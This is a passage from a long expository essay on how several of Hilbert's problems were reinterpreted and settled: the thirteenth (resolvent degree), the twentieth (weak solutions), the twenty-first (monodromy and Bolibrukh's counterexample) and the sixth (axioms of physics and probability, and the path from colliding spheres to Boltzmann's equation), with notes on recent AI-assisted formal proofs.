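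The American algebraist Richard Brauer gave the general question an exact form in 1975, and Arnold and Goro Shimura did nearly the same a year later. The *resolvent degree* RD(n) is the smallest number d such that a root of the general equation of degree n can be computed from its coefficients in finitely many steps, using only arithmetic and algebraic functions of at most d variables. RD(2) is 1, because the quadratic formula needs only arithmetic and a square root. RD(5) is also 1, although the general fifth-degree equation can't be solved with only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on). Erland Bring showed in 1786 that arithmetic and radicals are enough to reduce it to x⁵ + ax + 1 = 0, whose solution depends only on a.

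Hilbert conjectured that RD(6) = 2, RD(7) = 3 and RD(8) = 4. Hamilton's reductions show that these values cannot be larger, but nobody has proved that any of them exceeds 1. Reichstein (2022) notes in *Hilbert's 13th Problem for Algebraic Groups* that nobody has found a case of any degree where one-variable functions are provably not enough. Mathematicians can prove lower bounds if the root must be reached in a single step. Degree 5 then needs two parameters, but only one if several steps are allowed, because intermediate quantities that are not part of the final answer can simplify the work. A lower bound for the resolvent degree has to rule out every multi-step method that uses fewer parameters.

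Farb and Wolfson write that there has been no progress on the three conjectures since Hilbert stated them, but they showed that the degree 6 conjecture is equivalent to a question about finding the 27 straight lines on a cubic surface when 12 of them are already known. Edens and Reichstein (2025), in *Hilbert's 13th problem in prime characteristic*, proved that all three conjectures can fail in number systems where adding 1 to itself a certain prime number of times gives 0. They describe the original conjectures, over the complex numbers, as open, and the degree 7 conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026.

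### What Hilbert meant

Hilbert's 1900 text supports the continuous reading. He wrote that one would have to show that the equation cannot be solved with "any continuous functions of only two arguments". The curves on a chart also need not be algebraic.

The evidence for the algebraic reading comes mostly from Hilbert's later work. In a 1927 paper on the ninth-degree equation, he wrote about the existence of algebraic functions. Wolfson's *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* explains how Hilbert's sketch in that paper leads from the lines on a cubic surface to a formula with algebraic functions of four variables. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Hilbert's thirteenth problem* gives the algebraic question as the original and the continuous one as a later version, but it relies on a phrase from the 1927 paper.

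Hilbert may have seen little need to choose between continuous and algebraic functions. He expected a negative answer, and a proof that no continuous functions suffice would, roughly speaking, have ruled out algebraic ones too. The algebraic question needed a separate answer only because the answer for continuous functions turned out to be positive.

For decades afterwards, most mathematicians considered the problem solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Resurrect Hilbert's 13th Problem* (2021), Benson Farb learned otherwise around 2016 from an essay in which Arnold called the problem open. Arnold had spent four decades on the algebraic version, which he and Kolmogorov had left unanswered. Farb and his collaborators think fewer people worked on that version because they believed the problem was closed. Brauer's 1975 paper had never been cited.

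### Problem 21: monodromy

The twenty-first problem concerns linear differential equations, which relate unknown functions to their rates of change. One example is y′ = y/(2z), where z is a complex number. The coefficient 1/(2z) is infinite at z = 0, so 0 is a singular point. The function √z solves the equation, and it becomes −√z when followed once around 0. Monodromy is this change in the solutions after a trip around a singular point. For a system of p equations in p unknown functions, each trip mixes the solutions, and a p × p matrix describes how.

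Finding the monodromy of a given equation is straightforward in principle. Hilbert asked for a proof of the reverse, that for any given singular points and a matrix for each, there is always a linear differential equation "of the Fuchsian class" with those points and that monodromy. The matrices must be consistent with one another, because going around all the singular points together has to leave every solution unchanged.

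Two conditions on a singular point matter here. It is *regular* if the solutions grow no faster than some power of 1/z as z approaches it (taking the point to be 0). It is *Fuchsian* if the coefficients of the system grow no faster than 1/z. Every Fuchsian point is regular, but the converse is false for systems. Take

y₁′ = y₂/z², y₂′ = 0.

The system y₁′ = y₂/z², y₂′ = 0 has solutions y₂ = c and y₁ = d − c/z, where c and d are constants. They grow no faster than 1/z near 0, so 0 is a regular singular point, but the system is not Fuchsian because the coefficient 1/z² has a double pole there.

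The two conditions were easy to confuse because they are equivalent for a single equation. Lazarus Fuchs proved in the 1860s that a singular point of such an equation is regular exactly when the growth of the coefficients there stays within a certain limit. Hilbert's explanation of the problem mixes the two conditions. He names the Fuchsian class, but then describes the functions he wants as ones that "may become infinite of only finite order", which is the condition for a regular point.

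### Plemelj's proof and Bolibrukh's counterexample

Problem 21 fails when read literally as asking for a single equation, because such an equation generally has too few free parameters. According to *Problème de Plateau, équations fuchsiennes et problème de Riemann-Hilbert* (2010), a second-order Fuchsian equation with n singular points has 3n − 4 free parameters, while the possible monodromies have n − 3 more. With four points, the equation has 8 parameters and the monodromies have 9, so most monodromies have no corresponding equation. Mathematicians therefore took the problem to be about systems of equations.

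In 1908 the Slovene mathematician Josip Plemelj published a proof for systems. He constructed a system with the required monodromy in which every singular point was Fuchsian except possibly one, which was regular. He argued that a change of variables would make that point Fuchsian too. *Quantitative theory of ordinary differential equations and tangential Hilbert 16th problem* states that this step works if the monodromy matrix at that point is diagonalizable. This means that there is a basis of solutions, each of which is multiplied by a constant on a trip around the point. Solutions that contain a logarithm violate the condition, because ln z gains 2πi on each trip around 0.

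In the small system above, substituting u = zy₁ gives u′ = (u + y₂)/z, which makes 0 Fuchsian but creates a new singular point at infinity. Substituting u = y₁ + y₂/z instead gives u′ = 0, with no new singular point. Plemelj's argument works only if a substitution like the second exists in every case.

Mathematicians accepted his result for about 80 years. *On the origins of Riemann-Hilbert problems in mathematics* (2020) describes how research moved on to constructing Fuchsian systems explicitly. Then Andrei Bolibrukh found a system of three equations with four singular points, all regular, and showed that no Fuchsian system with the same singular points can have the same monodromy. Accounts date the discovery to between 1988 and 1990. The answer to Hilbert's question is therefore no for Fuchsian systems.

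| What has to exist | Always possible? | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| A single Fuchsian equation | No | A count of parameters |
| A system with only Fuchsian points | No | Bolibrukh, about 1989 |
| A system with only regular points | Yes | Plemelj, 1908 |

The answer is still yes in many cases. In 1992 Bolibrukh and Vladimir Kostov proved that a Fuchsian system always exists if the monodromy is irreducible, meaning that no smaller family of solutions mixes only within itself. A Fuchsian system also always exists if we allow one additional singular point that leaves the solutions unchanged.

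Unlike the thirteenth problem, the twenty-first left no lasting disagreement, because both conditions were exact and mathematicians could settle each version separately. The mistake was in a proof, and writing that proof out in Lean would have exposed it.

### Problem 20: extending the notion of a solution

The twentieth problem asks whether minimization problems of a certain kind always have a solution. A typical one is to find the surface of least area with a given boundary. Riemann and others had taken for granted that a minimum exists in a similar problem, until Karl Weierstrass showed in 1870 that such a problem can lack one. In a version of his example, u(x) must go from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1 while making the integral of x²u′² as small as possible. If u stays at −1 until x = −ε, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = ε, and stays there, the integral is 2ε/3, which approaches zero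 as ε shrinks. The integral can never equal zero, because u would have to be constant on each side of 0 and jump in between.

Hilbert restricted his question to "regular" problems, which exclude this example, and allowed some assumptions about the boundary. He also added the condition that, if need be, "the notion of a solution shall be suitably extended".

A stretched string shows why an extension may be needed. Fix its ends at x = 0 and x = 1, and pull it sideways at the midpoint with a force of 1. In suitable units, its displacement u minimizes the energy

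E(u) = ½∫u′² dx − u(½).

The answer is tent-shaped, with u = x/2 up to the midpoint and u = (1 − x)/2 after it. But the usual differential equation for a string involves the second derivative u″, which doesn't exist at the tip of the tent. The problem therefore has no solution in the ordinary sense, which requires a second derivative everywhere.

The remedy is to test u against other functions instead of differentiating it twice. Let v be any function that is zero at both ends and has a slope except perhaps at a few corners. Then u is a *weak solution* if

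∫u′v′ dx = v(½)

for every such v. The tent passes. Its slope is ½ on the left and −½ on the right, and each half contributes ½v(½) to the integral. Expanding the energy and using this equation gives E(u + v) = E(u) + ½∫v′² dx, so any change to the tent raises the energy. The weak solution is therefore the only minimizer.

Weak solutions also made it much easier to prove that solutions exist. One takes a sequence of functions whose energies approach the lowest possible value and shows that it has a limit. The limit may not have the derivatives that an ordinary solution needs, but it belongs to a larger class of functions that Sergei Sobolev and others developed in the 1930s.

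### Why mathematicians accepted weak solutions

The extension discarded nothing, because every ordinary solution is also a weak one. Evidence that it rarely added anything unwanted settled the matter. In 1957 and 1958 Ennio De Giorgi and John Nash independently proved the key step in showing that, for regular problems with one unknown function, weak solutions are smooth if the data are. This also completed the main part of Hilbert's nineteenth problem, which asks whether the solutions of regular problems are always analytic. Mathematicians can therefore prove that a weak solution exists, which is easier, and then show that it is an ordinary one. Where a weak solution has a corner, as the string does, the corner is usually part of what they wanted to describe.

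An extension can admit too many solutions, however. Suppose that u is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere between them. No differentiable function satisfies this, because its slope would be zero at its highest or lowest point. If one allows corners, the tent 1 − |x| works, but so do zigzags with any number of teeth. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced a stricter definition in 1983 that admits only the tent.

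Hilbert's other proviso, about the boundary, is also necessary. Suppose, for example, that a surface of least area over the ring between two concentric circles of radius 1 and 2 must have height zero on the outer circle and height h on the inner one. If h is more than about 1.32, no function on the ring gives such a surface. One can extend the notion of a solution again by adding a vertical wall above the inner circle, but the function then no longer has the prescribed height on that circle. The Simons Foundation lists the status of the nineteenth, twentieth and twenty-third problems as "It's complicated".

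### When a wider question still answers the old one

When a problem is reformulated to allow a wider class of solutions, a proof that the wider class contains no solution also rules out the narrower one. If a solution is found in the wider class, someone still has to show that it belongs to the narrower class, or that the original question didn't depend on that restriction. So a reformulation of this kind clearly keeps the original aim if someone can prove that the new answer also settles the old question.

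For the twentieth problem, De Giorgi and Nash's work made it possible to get from generalized solutions back to smooth ones. For the twenty-first, Plemelj thought he could always turn his regular systems into Fuchsian ones, but Bolibrukh proved that this is impossible in general. Plemelj's systems are still enough for people who, like Riemann, mainly want functions with a given monodromy, but not for those who need Fuchsian coefficients. Nobody has found a way to get from Kolmogorov's continuous solution of the thirteenth problem to an algebraic one, and the jagged functions in his formula give no hint of how to do it. The continuous version still serves, at least in principle, readers who want to solve equations with charts.

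Without such a proof, mathematicians can compare the two versions on familiar cases, which is reasonable but can mislead. Regular and Fuchsian points coincide for single equations, the familiar case in 1900, and this helped to hide the difference. Replacing the comparison with a proof can also take a long time. De Giorgi published his theorem 57 years after Hilbert suggested extending the notion of a solution, and Bolibrukh's counterexample came about 80 years after Plemelj's paper.

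## The sixth problem: how a request for the axioms of physics broke into separate questions

The main sentence of Hilbert's sixth problem, "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics", contains no exact question, whereas his wording of the thirteenth, twentieth and twenty-first problems allowed several. His model was his own 1899 book on the foundations of geometry. He asked mathematicians "to treat in the same manner, by means of axioms, those physical sciences" where mathematics "plays an important part", and put probability and mechanics first.

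In *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, Corry calls the sixth problem a general task for which Hilbert set "no clear criteria". It covers any science in which mathematics becomes important, so the list of sciences is open-ended. Hilbert left electrodynamics out in 1900, but by 1905 he was teaching a course on axioms that covered it along with mechanics, thermodynamics, probability, the kinetic theory of gases, insurance mathematics and psychophysics (the measurement of sensations).

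The standard Hilbert had used for geometry does not provide a test either. In 1899 he wanted axioms that were simple, independent of one another and complete, meaning that all the known theorems should follow from them. He never gave a formal criterion for simplicity. Completeness in this sense works for Euclid's geometry, whose main theorems had been familiar for centuries, but experiments keep adding to what a physical theory has to cover. For physics, Hilbert proposed starting with a few axioms that cover as many phenomena as possible, then adding others for more special theories and proving each time that the new axioms are compatible with the old, a process that mathematicians can continue indefinitely.

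### What Hilbert wanted from axioms

Corry finds from Hilbert's lecture notes that the sixth problem is the only one of the 23 that occupied Hilbert for almost his whole career, from 1894 at the latest until 1932. This makes it hard to believe the many histories that dismiss the problem as a slip, or as an artificial addition to a list of real mathematics.

Hilbert thought of geometry as a natural science. In an 1891 course he told students that space comes to us through the senses, as the facts of mechanics do, and is not a product of thought. Geometry was just further along than mechanics. Everybody accepted its basic facts, so one could reduce them to a short list and derive the rest by logic, while physicists were still rearranging the basic concepts of mechanics. In a December 1899 letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, Hilbert complained that physicists add one assumption after another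 without checking for contradictions, and so "often allow sheer nonsense" into their work.

Axioms were therefore a way to examine an existing theory. In his 1905 course, Hilbert compared science to a building whose occupants first make comfortable rooms and strengthen the foundations only when these show signs of giving way. He considered this the healthy order. Nobody, then, could have finished the sixth problem before physics itself was finished. Hilbert also expected axioms to change. He often mentioned Gauss's measurement of a triangle between three mountain peaks, which agreed with Euclid, and said that if a later measurement disagreed, the axiom of parallels would probably be the one to revise. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, led physicists to make roughly that revision in 1915.

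### Mechanics, thermodynamics and the foundations of 1915

Georg Hamel, who earned his doctorate under Hilbert, began publishing axioms for mechanics in about 1908 and gave a full account in 1927. His work made a hidden assumption explicit. For continuous matter, such as a steel beam, the law that governs rotation does not follow from Newton's law of force and acceleration, so Hamel listed the missing assumption as a separate axiom. Walter Noll produced a different set of axioms for continuous bodies in the late 1950s, and there is no test for choosing between the two.

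Constantin Carathéodory published axioms for thermodynamics in 1909. Physicists had based the subject on heat, which they found difficult to define. Carathéodory began with a system in an insulated container, whose state can change only through work, such as moving a piston or stirring. His first axiom is that the work needed to get from one state to another depends only on the two states. This defines energy, and heat is then any change in energy that work does not account for. His second axiom is that every state has others arbitrarily close to it that the system cannot reach while insulated. Stirring warms a gas, for example, but no work will leave an insulated gas colder at the same volume. From these axioms and some assumptions about smoothness, he proved that absolute temperature and entropy exist. Experiment is still needed to determine whether entropy rises or falls. In 1999, Elliott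 Lieb and Jakob Yngvason derived entropy from different axioms, without the smoothness assumptions.

Hilbert's own attempt was much more ambitious. On 20 November 1915 he presented to the Göttingen scientific society what he saw as an axiomatic foundation for all of physics. Its two axioms were that the laws of nature follow from a single function of the gravitational and electromagnetic fields, and that this function does not depend on the choice of coordinates. From them he derived 14 equations, ten for gravity and four for electromagnetism. *Hilbert's Axiomatic Method and His "Foundations of Physics"* cautions against equating his axiomatic method with this derivation, since his lecture courses from 1905 onwards show that the method also included a logical investigation of what a theory assumes.

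Einstein presented the final form of his own equations for gravity five days later. Physicists kept the equations for gravity but dropped the rest of Hilbert's theory, because it relied on Gustav Mie's idea that all matter consists of electromagnetic fields. Until about 1912, Hilbert had expected to reduce physics to mechanics instead.

### What was unclear about probability

Probability is an odd item in a list of physical sciences, but Hilbert included it because the kinetic theory of gases uses averages over huge numbers of molecules. Corry adds that insurance and the treatment of errors in astronomical measurements also mattered to him.

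The usual definition of probability in 1900 went back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who divided the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones. "Equally possible" is hard to define without already relying on the idea of probability, and the definition breaks down when there are infinitely many cases. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random in the disc.

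Hilbert referred readers to a lecture by Georg Bohlmann, an actuarial mathematician in Göttingen. Bohlmann's axioms were close to the probability rules schoolchildren now learn. The probability of an event is a number between 0 and 1, and a certain event has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that both of two events happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. However, Bohlmann did not define an event, so proofs could not treat events as mathematical objects. His addition rule also covered only finitely many events, which is too few for questions about what happens in the long run.

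### Von Mises's random sequences

In 1919 Richard von Mises tried to define probability by what people observe. He considered an endless sequence of results, such as coin tosses, and defined the probability of heads as the limit that the share of heads approaches. He required that this limit exist and that it be the same in any part of the sequence picked out by a rule that does not look at the result being picked. The second condition means that no system of choosing when to bet will help a gambler. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on meets the first condition with limit 1/2 but fails the second, because the rule "take every second toss" gives only tails.

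Critics replied that no such sequence exists. In any sequence with infinitely many heads, the heads occur at some list of positions, and "take those positions" is a rule that selects only heads. Von Mises answered that one may not use knowledge of the results, but this restricts how a person finds a rule, not which rules exist. Abraham Wald showed in 1937 that suitable sequences do exist if the rules are limited to a countable list fixed in advance. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural list, the rules that an algorithm can carry out. He could do so because he and Turing had defined "algorithm" four years earlier. The same definition made the tenth problem exact and repaired part of the sixth.

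Jean Ville had meanwhile found a more serious flaw. He proved in 1939 that for any such list of rules, some sequence meets both conditions with limit 1/2 even though heads never fall behind tails. A fair coin would almost certainly not behave like that, and a gambler who varied the size of the bets could profit from it. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf gave a definition of a random sequence that avoids this problem, but by then most mathematicians had long been using a different foundation for probability.

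### Kolmogorov's axioms

Andrey Kolmogorov, who later worked on the thirteenth problem, published his axioms in 1933. He began with a set Ω of possible outcomes. Events are subsets of Ω. The collection of events includes Ω itself, the complement of every event (the outcomes outside it), and the union of any sequence of events. A probability P assigns a number to every event so that:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
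2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … have an outcome in common, then P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Everything else is a definition. The probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), if P(B) is not zero. A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A)P(B).

Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, for the number of tosses, and outcome n has probability 1/2ⁿ. These numbers add up to 1, as the second axiom requires. (The coin could in principle land tails forever, but that has probability zero, so one can leave it out.) The event "the number of tosses is even" contains infinitely many outcomes, and the third axiom gives its probability as

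1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

Given that the number is even, the probability that it is 2 is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. Bohlmann's addition rule would not have been enough for the first step.

The third axiom also rules out some things that sound reasonable, such as choosing a whole number at random with all of them equally likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to 0 if each were zero and to infinity if each were the same positive number. Under the axioms, Bertrand's puzzle is no longer a paradox, because the words "a random chord" don't specify which of his three methods to use. Each method defines a different probability on the set of chords, and all three satisfy the axioms.

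Kolmogorov's system won largely because it made probability a special case of an existing theory. Henri Lebesgue had developed a general theory of length, area and integration from 1902, and probabilities obey the same rules as areas within a region of total area 1. Mathematicians could therefore apply Lebesgue's theorems to probability, including to processes that evolve continuously in time, which were awkward to describe with von Mises's sequences. Von Mises had defined an event's probability as the value approached by the share of trials in which it happens. Kolmogorov's system made this a theorem, which states that in independent repetitions the share approaches the event's probability, except in a set of cases with probability zero. Kolmogorov could also prove his axioms consistent in one line, since a set with a single outcome of probability 1 satisfies them all.

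Other axiom systems for probability exist, and mathematicians have proved some of them equivalent to one another, but Gorban and Karlin (2013), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, describe Kolmogorov's axioms as the accepted standard. No theorem established that he had answered Hilbert, so the evidence is that people who worked on probability adopted his axioms and stopped looking for others.

### What a probability is

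Any numbers that obey Kolmogorov's rules qualify as probabilities, whether or not they describe anything random, so he did not define probability in the sense von Mises had attempted. He referred readers to von Mises for the connection with experience.

The theorem about repeated trials does not supply such a connection by itself, because it holds "except in a set of cases with probability zero", so one must already know what probability means to apply it. It also implies nothing definite about a finite number of trials. And some probabilities concern events that are not repeated. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a particular war will break out this year, there is no series of identical years in which to count wars.

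Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a probability is a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets they would accept. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that wins a dollar if it doesn't, pays $1.20 for a certain dollar. Betting rates must obey the addition rule to prevent sure losses of this kind. De Finetti accepted the rule only for finitely many events, while Kolmogorov's third axiom extends it to infinite sequences of events, so people who share the everyday rules still disagree about the full axiom.

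Hilbert asked for axioms, and on that reading the part of the problem about probability was answered after 33 years. Some hoped the axioms would also settle what probability is, but that question is still open.

### Quantum theory and a second kind of probability

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that physicists developed from 1925, gave mathematicians a reason to reopen the subject. The theory predicts only the probabilities of results, and the way it computes them was unfamiliar.

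Hilbert responded quickly with a seminar on the new theory, and in 1928 he published an axiomatic treatment with his assistants John von Neumann and Lothar Nordheim. According to Gorban (2018), in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, the three wanted to state the physical requirements so clearly that only one mathematical model would fit them. They separated the physical axioms from the mathematical machinery and from its interpretation.

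Von Neumann's 1932 book gave quantum mechanics the form that physicists still use. A vector of length 1, in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, describes the state of a system. Each measurable quantity corresponds to an operator, which turns vectors into other vectors, and the possible results are numbers that the operator determines. The probability of a result is the square of the length of the state's projection onto the directions that correspond to that result. Between measurements the state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, and at a measurement it jumps. The axioms do not specify which physical processes count as measurements, and physicists still disagree about this.

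These probabilities do not always fit Kolmogorov's scheme in the obvious way. Physicists can produce pairs of photons (particles of light) that always give the same result when both meet polarizing filters set at the same angle. If the angles differ by θ, the two results differ with probability sin²θ. Suppose that every pair carries a definite result for each of the angles 0°, 30° and 60°, and call these results A, B and C. If A differs from C, then either A differs from B or B differs from C. Kolmogorov's axioms therefore imply

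P(A ≠ C) ≤ P(A ≠ B) + P(B ≠ C).

Quantum mechanics gives 3/4 on the left and 1/4 + 1/4 on the right, and experiments of this type agree with it. No single set of outcomes can contain all three results with the observed probabilities. Kolmogorov's axioms still work for each pair of angles separately, so they are not wrong, but they do not specify how to fit the separate cases together.

Gorban reports that most probabilists learned of the conflict only in 1950, when Richard Feynman explained it at a conference in Berkeley, 17 years after Kolmogorov's book. He also quotes Luigi Accardi's view that quantum theory split the sixth problem into three questions: what the axioms of classical probability are, what the axioms of quantum probability are, and how the two are related. Hilbert could have asked only the first in 1900.

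The axioms of quantum mechanics are now exact enough for a computer to work with. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes an AI system that was given a textbook by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang, a library of mathematics and the postulates of quantum mechanics. The system formalized 505 of the 509 items within its scope in Lean and corrected 24 errors in the book. It separates the physical postulates from the mathematics, much as Hilbert and his assistants had proposed. It covers only finite-dimensional spaces, which suffice for quantum computing but not for the position of a moving particle.

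### Quantum fields and the Yang–Mills proof

Quantum field theory combines quantum mechanics with Einstein's special theory of relativity, and physicists use it to describe all the known forces except gravity. Its calculations agree extremely well with experiment but rely on steps that mathematicians could not justify. In the early 1950s Arthur Wightman wrote down conditions that such a theory should meet, and he published them with Lars Gårding in 1964. They include the requirements that the theory obeys the symmetries of special relativity, that energy is never negative, that there is exactly one state of empty space, and that measurements at two places cannot affect each other if light does not have time to travel between them.

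Wightman's successors had to prove that the theories in use satisfied any axioms at all, whereas Hamel and Carathéodory had found axioms for theories that everyone knew how to use. In March 2026, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues) gave a proof in Lean for the simplest case in four dimensions, a field whose particles never interact. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *Formalization of QFT?* that mathematicians had understood this case long ago, and asks why one should adopt the paper's definition. That definition comes from a book by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe and differs from the earlier axioms of Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader, who wanted theirs to imply Wightman's.

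The forces inside the atomic nucleus were the important case. Physicists describe them with a type of theory that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that a mathematical object with the required properties can be constructed. The company gave the proof to five physicists and mathematicians under the Nobel laureate David Gross instead of publishing it. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that a first release followed on 10 November, with a part still missing.

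In *Yang-Mills Exists*, the physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026) explains that he had expected AI not to settle this question soon. He believed AI could solve hard problems, but he thought this one was partly social, because experts would have to agree that a particular construction was what they had wanted. He now thinks he was probably wrong.

The committee's experience partly supports his earlier view. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day, because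 a formal statement had been in Mathlib well before the proof. Experts were still working out the exact statement for Yang–Mills theory after the proof had arrived, some seventy years after Wightman's axioms.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

### Fulfilled in part, never-ending or the wrong request

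| Subject | Theory dates from | Axioms | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 1687 | Hamel, from about 1908 | Which list to prefer |
| Thermodynamics | 1850s | Carathéodory, 1909 | How entropy arises from the motion of atoms |
| Gravity | 1915 | Hilbert and Einstein, 1915 | How to combine it with quantum theory |
| Probability | 1654 | Kolmogorov, 1933 | What a probability is |
| Quantum mechanics | 1925 | Von Neumann, 1932 | What counts as a measurement |
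| Quantum field theory | late 1920s | Wightman, early 1950s | Which theories in use satisfy them |

The newer theories were axiomatized within a few decades, while mechanics took more than two centuries. This probably reflects a change in habits more than a difference in difficulty. After Hilbert, mathematicians looked for axioms while a theory was still new.

Gorban and Karlin consider the part on probability and the statistical physics of systems in equilibrium "essentially fulfilled", but they doubt that anyone can formulate criteria for the general request. The Simons Foundation comes closer to calling the whole problem solved. It says that Hilbert mainly had probability and fluid mechanics in mind, that Kolmogorov solved the first part, and that the recent derivation of the fluid equations from colliding atoms solved the second. This verdict depends on treating Hilbert's leading examples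 as the entire problem, although his sentence covers every physical science that relies on mathematics.

Wightman surveyed the problem in 94 pages in 1976. Corry cites that survey and one by Gnedenko as evidence that it has been hard to decide how much of the problem has been solved, and that mathematicians have put little effort into the problem as a whole. Gorban's answer in 2018 was that "the road to rigour is infinite". He thinks attempts at axiomatization clarify what a theory assumes, though the resulting order can be more complicated than the earlier confusion. He also thinks physicists may never find a single consistent theory and may have to keep working with several that contradict one another. They already do this with general relativity and quantum field theory.

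Many physicists never wanted the axioms Hilbert asked for. Max Born, who had worked closely with him, wrote in 1922 that physicists abhor the word "axiom" because it suggests a final truth. Born thought they had misunderstood Hilbert's method, which to him meant stating one's assumptions and then checking whether any are superfluous or contradictory. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, notes that most results of theoretical physics still rest on arguments that physicists trust without a rigorous proof. Physics has advanced without finished axioms, but that is a weak reason to call the request mistaken, since Hilbert himself had said that a science develops first and secures its foundations later.

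Gorban's verdict best fits Hilbert's wording in 1900, because a request that extends to sciences not yet invented can never be finished. But mathematicians can complete his narrower task in mechanics, which was to carry out the limiting processes that lead from atoms to the motion of continuous matter, by proving a theorem.

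## The sixth problem: from colliding atoms to the equations of fluids

Hilbert's narrower task in mechanics was to work out the limiting processes that lead from atoms to the motion of continuous matter. He thought Ludwig Boltzmann had only indicated these processes. Around the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians turned the task into an exact question for thin gases. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma answered that question in 2024 and 2025, but specialists disagree about how much of Hilbert's request the answer covers.

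### Spheres and fluids

The simplest model of a gas is a collection of N identical hard spheres of diameter ε. Each sphere moves in a straight line at constant speed until it touches another. Suppose that two spheres have velocities v and w when they touch, and let ω be the arrow of length 1 that points along the line joining their centres. Their new velocities are

v′ = v − ((v − w)·ω)ω and w′ = w + ((v − w)·ω)ω.

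When two spheres collide, they swap the parts of their velocities that lie along the line joining their centres and keep the rest. Total momentum and energy stay the same. Newton's laws give this rule for perfectly elastic spheres, and the derivation uses it as an axiom.

Describing a fluid takes only five numbers at each point: the density ρ, the three components of the flow velocity u, and the temperature T. The Euler equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in terms of these numbers and the pressure p. They also require a rule for p, which for a perfect gas is p = ρT in suitable units. The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water.

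### Boltzmann's equation

In 1872 Boltzmann proposed a description between these two. He replaced the list of all the spheres with a single function f(t, x, v), the density of spheres that are at position x with velocity v at time t. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes Deng on the aim of such work, which is to compress "this whole big system in terms of this single equation". For hard spheres the equation is

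∂f/∂t + v·∇f = α ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw.

The left side is the rate at which f changes along the path of a freely moving sphere. The right side is the effect of collisions, where the first product in the brackets is for those that produce a sphere with velocity v and the second is for those that change a sphere's velocity from v to another. The factor after the brackets is the speed at which two spheres approach each other, or zero if they are moving apart. The number α measures how frequent collisions are.

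Multiplying the two densities, as in f(v′)f(w′) and f(v)f(w), is valid only if the velocities of two spheres about to collide are independent, like two rolls of a die. Boltzmann assumed this independence, which physicists call molecular chaos. Anyone deriving his equation from Newton's laws has to prove it.

Hilbert himself worked on the step from Boltzmann's equation to fluids. In 1912 he considered a gas with very frequent collisions, set α = 1/δ, and looked for a solution of the form f = f₀ + δf₁ + δ²f₂ + …. When δ is tiny, the collision term outweighs everything else unless gains and losses cancel in f₀. The only functions for which they cancel are bell curves,

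f₀ = ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) · exp(−|v − u|²/2T),

where ρ, u and T may vary from place to place. The next term, f₁, exists only if ρ, u and T obey the Euler equations for a perfect gas. Carrying the expansion one step further adds a small viscosity, proportional to δ. Takaaki Nishida and Russel Caflisch turned the Euler part of this calculation into proofs for smooth flows in 1978 and 1980.

### Grad's scaling

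The step from spheres to Boltzmann's equation was harder even to state. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, a tribute to Deng, explains that it could not be posed as a clear mathematical question until Harold Grad specified how N and ε must change together. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, date Grad's prediction to 1949, though specialists usually cite his handbook article of 1958. The formalization time for this part of the sixth problem is therefore 49 or 58 years.

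The spheres move in a box with sides of length 1. In one unit of time, a sphere with speed 1 sweeps out a tube of length 1 and radius ε, and it hits any sphere whose centre lies in the tube. The tube has volume πε², so it contains about πNε² centres. If N grows as ε shrinks so that Nε² stays equal to a constant α, each sphere's collision rate stays the same. In d dimensions, the fixed quantity is Nε^(d−1).

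With α = 1 and ε = 1/1000, for example, the box holds a million spheres, which each collide about three times per unit of time and together fill only 0.05% of the box. With ε = 1/1,000,000, there are a trillion spheres, which still collide about three times each but fill only 0.00005% of the box. The gas therefore becomes ever emptier as it approaches the limit. In a cubic metre of air, N is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ and ε about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so α is about 4 million and the molecules fill roughly 0.08% of the space.

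Fluid equations appear in a second limit, in which α grows without bound. Collisions then restore Hilbert's bell curve at each point almost instantly, so ρ, u and T are enough to describe the gas.

### How reversible laws give an irreversible equation

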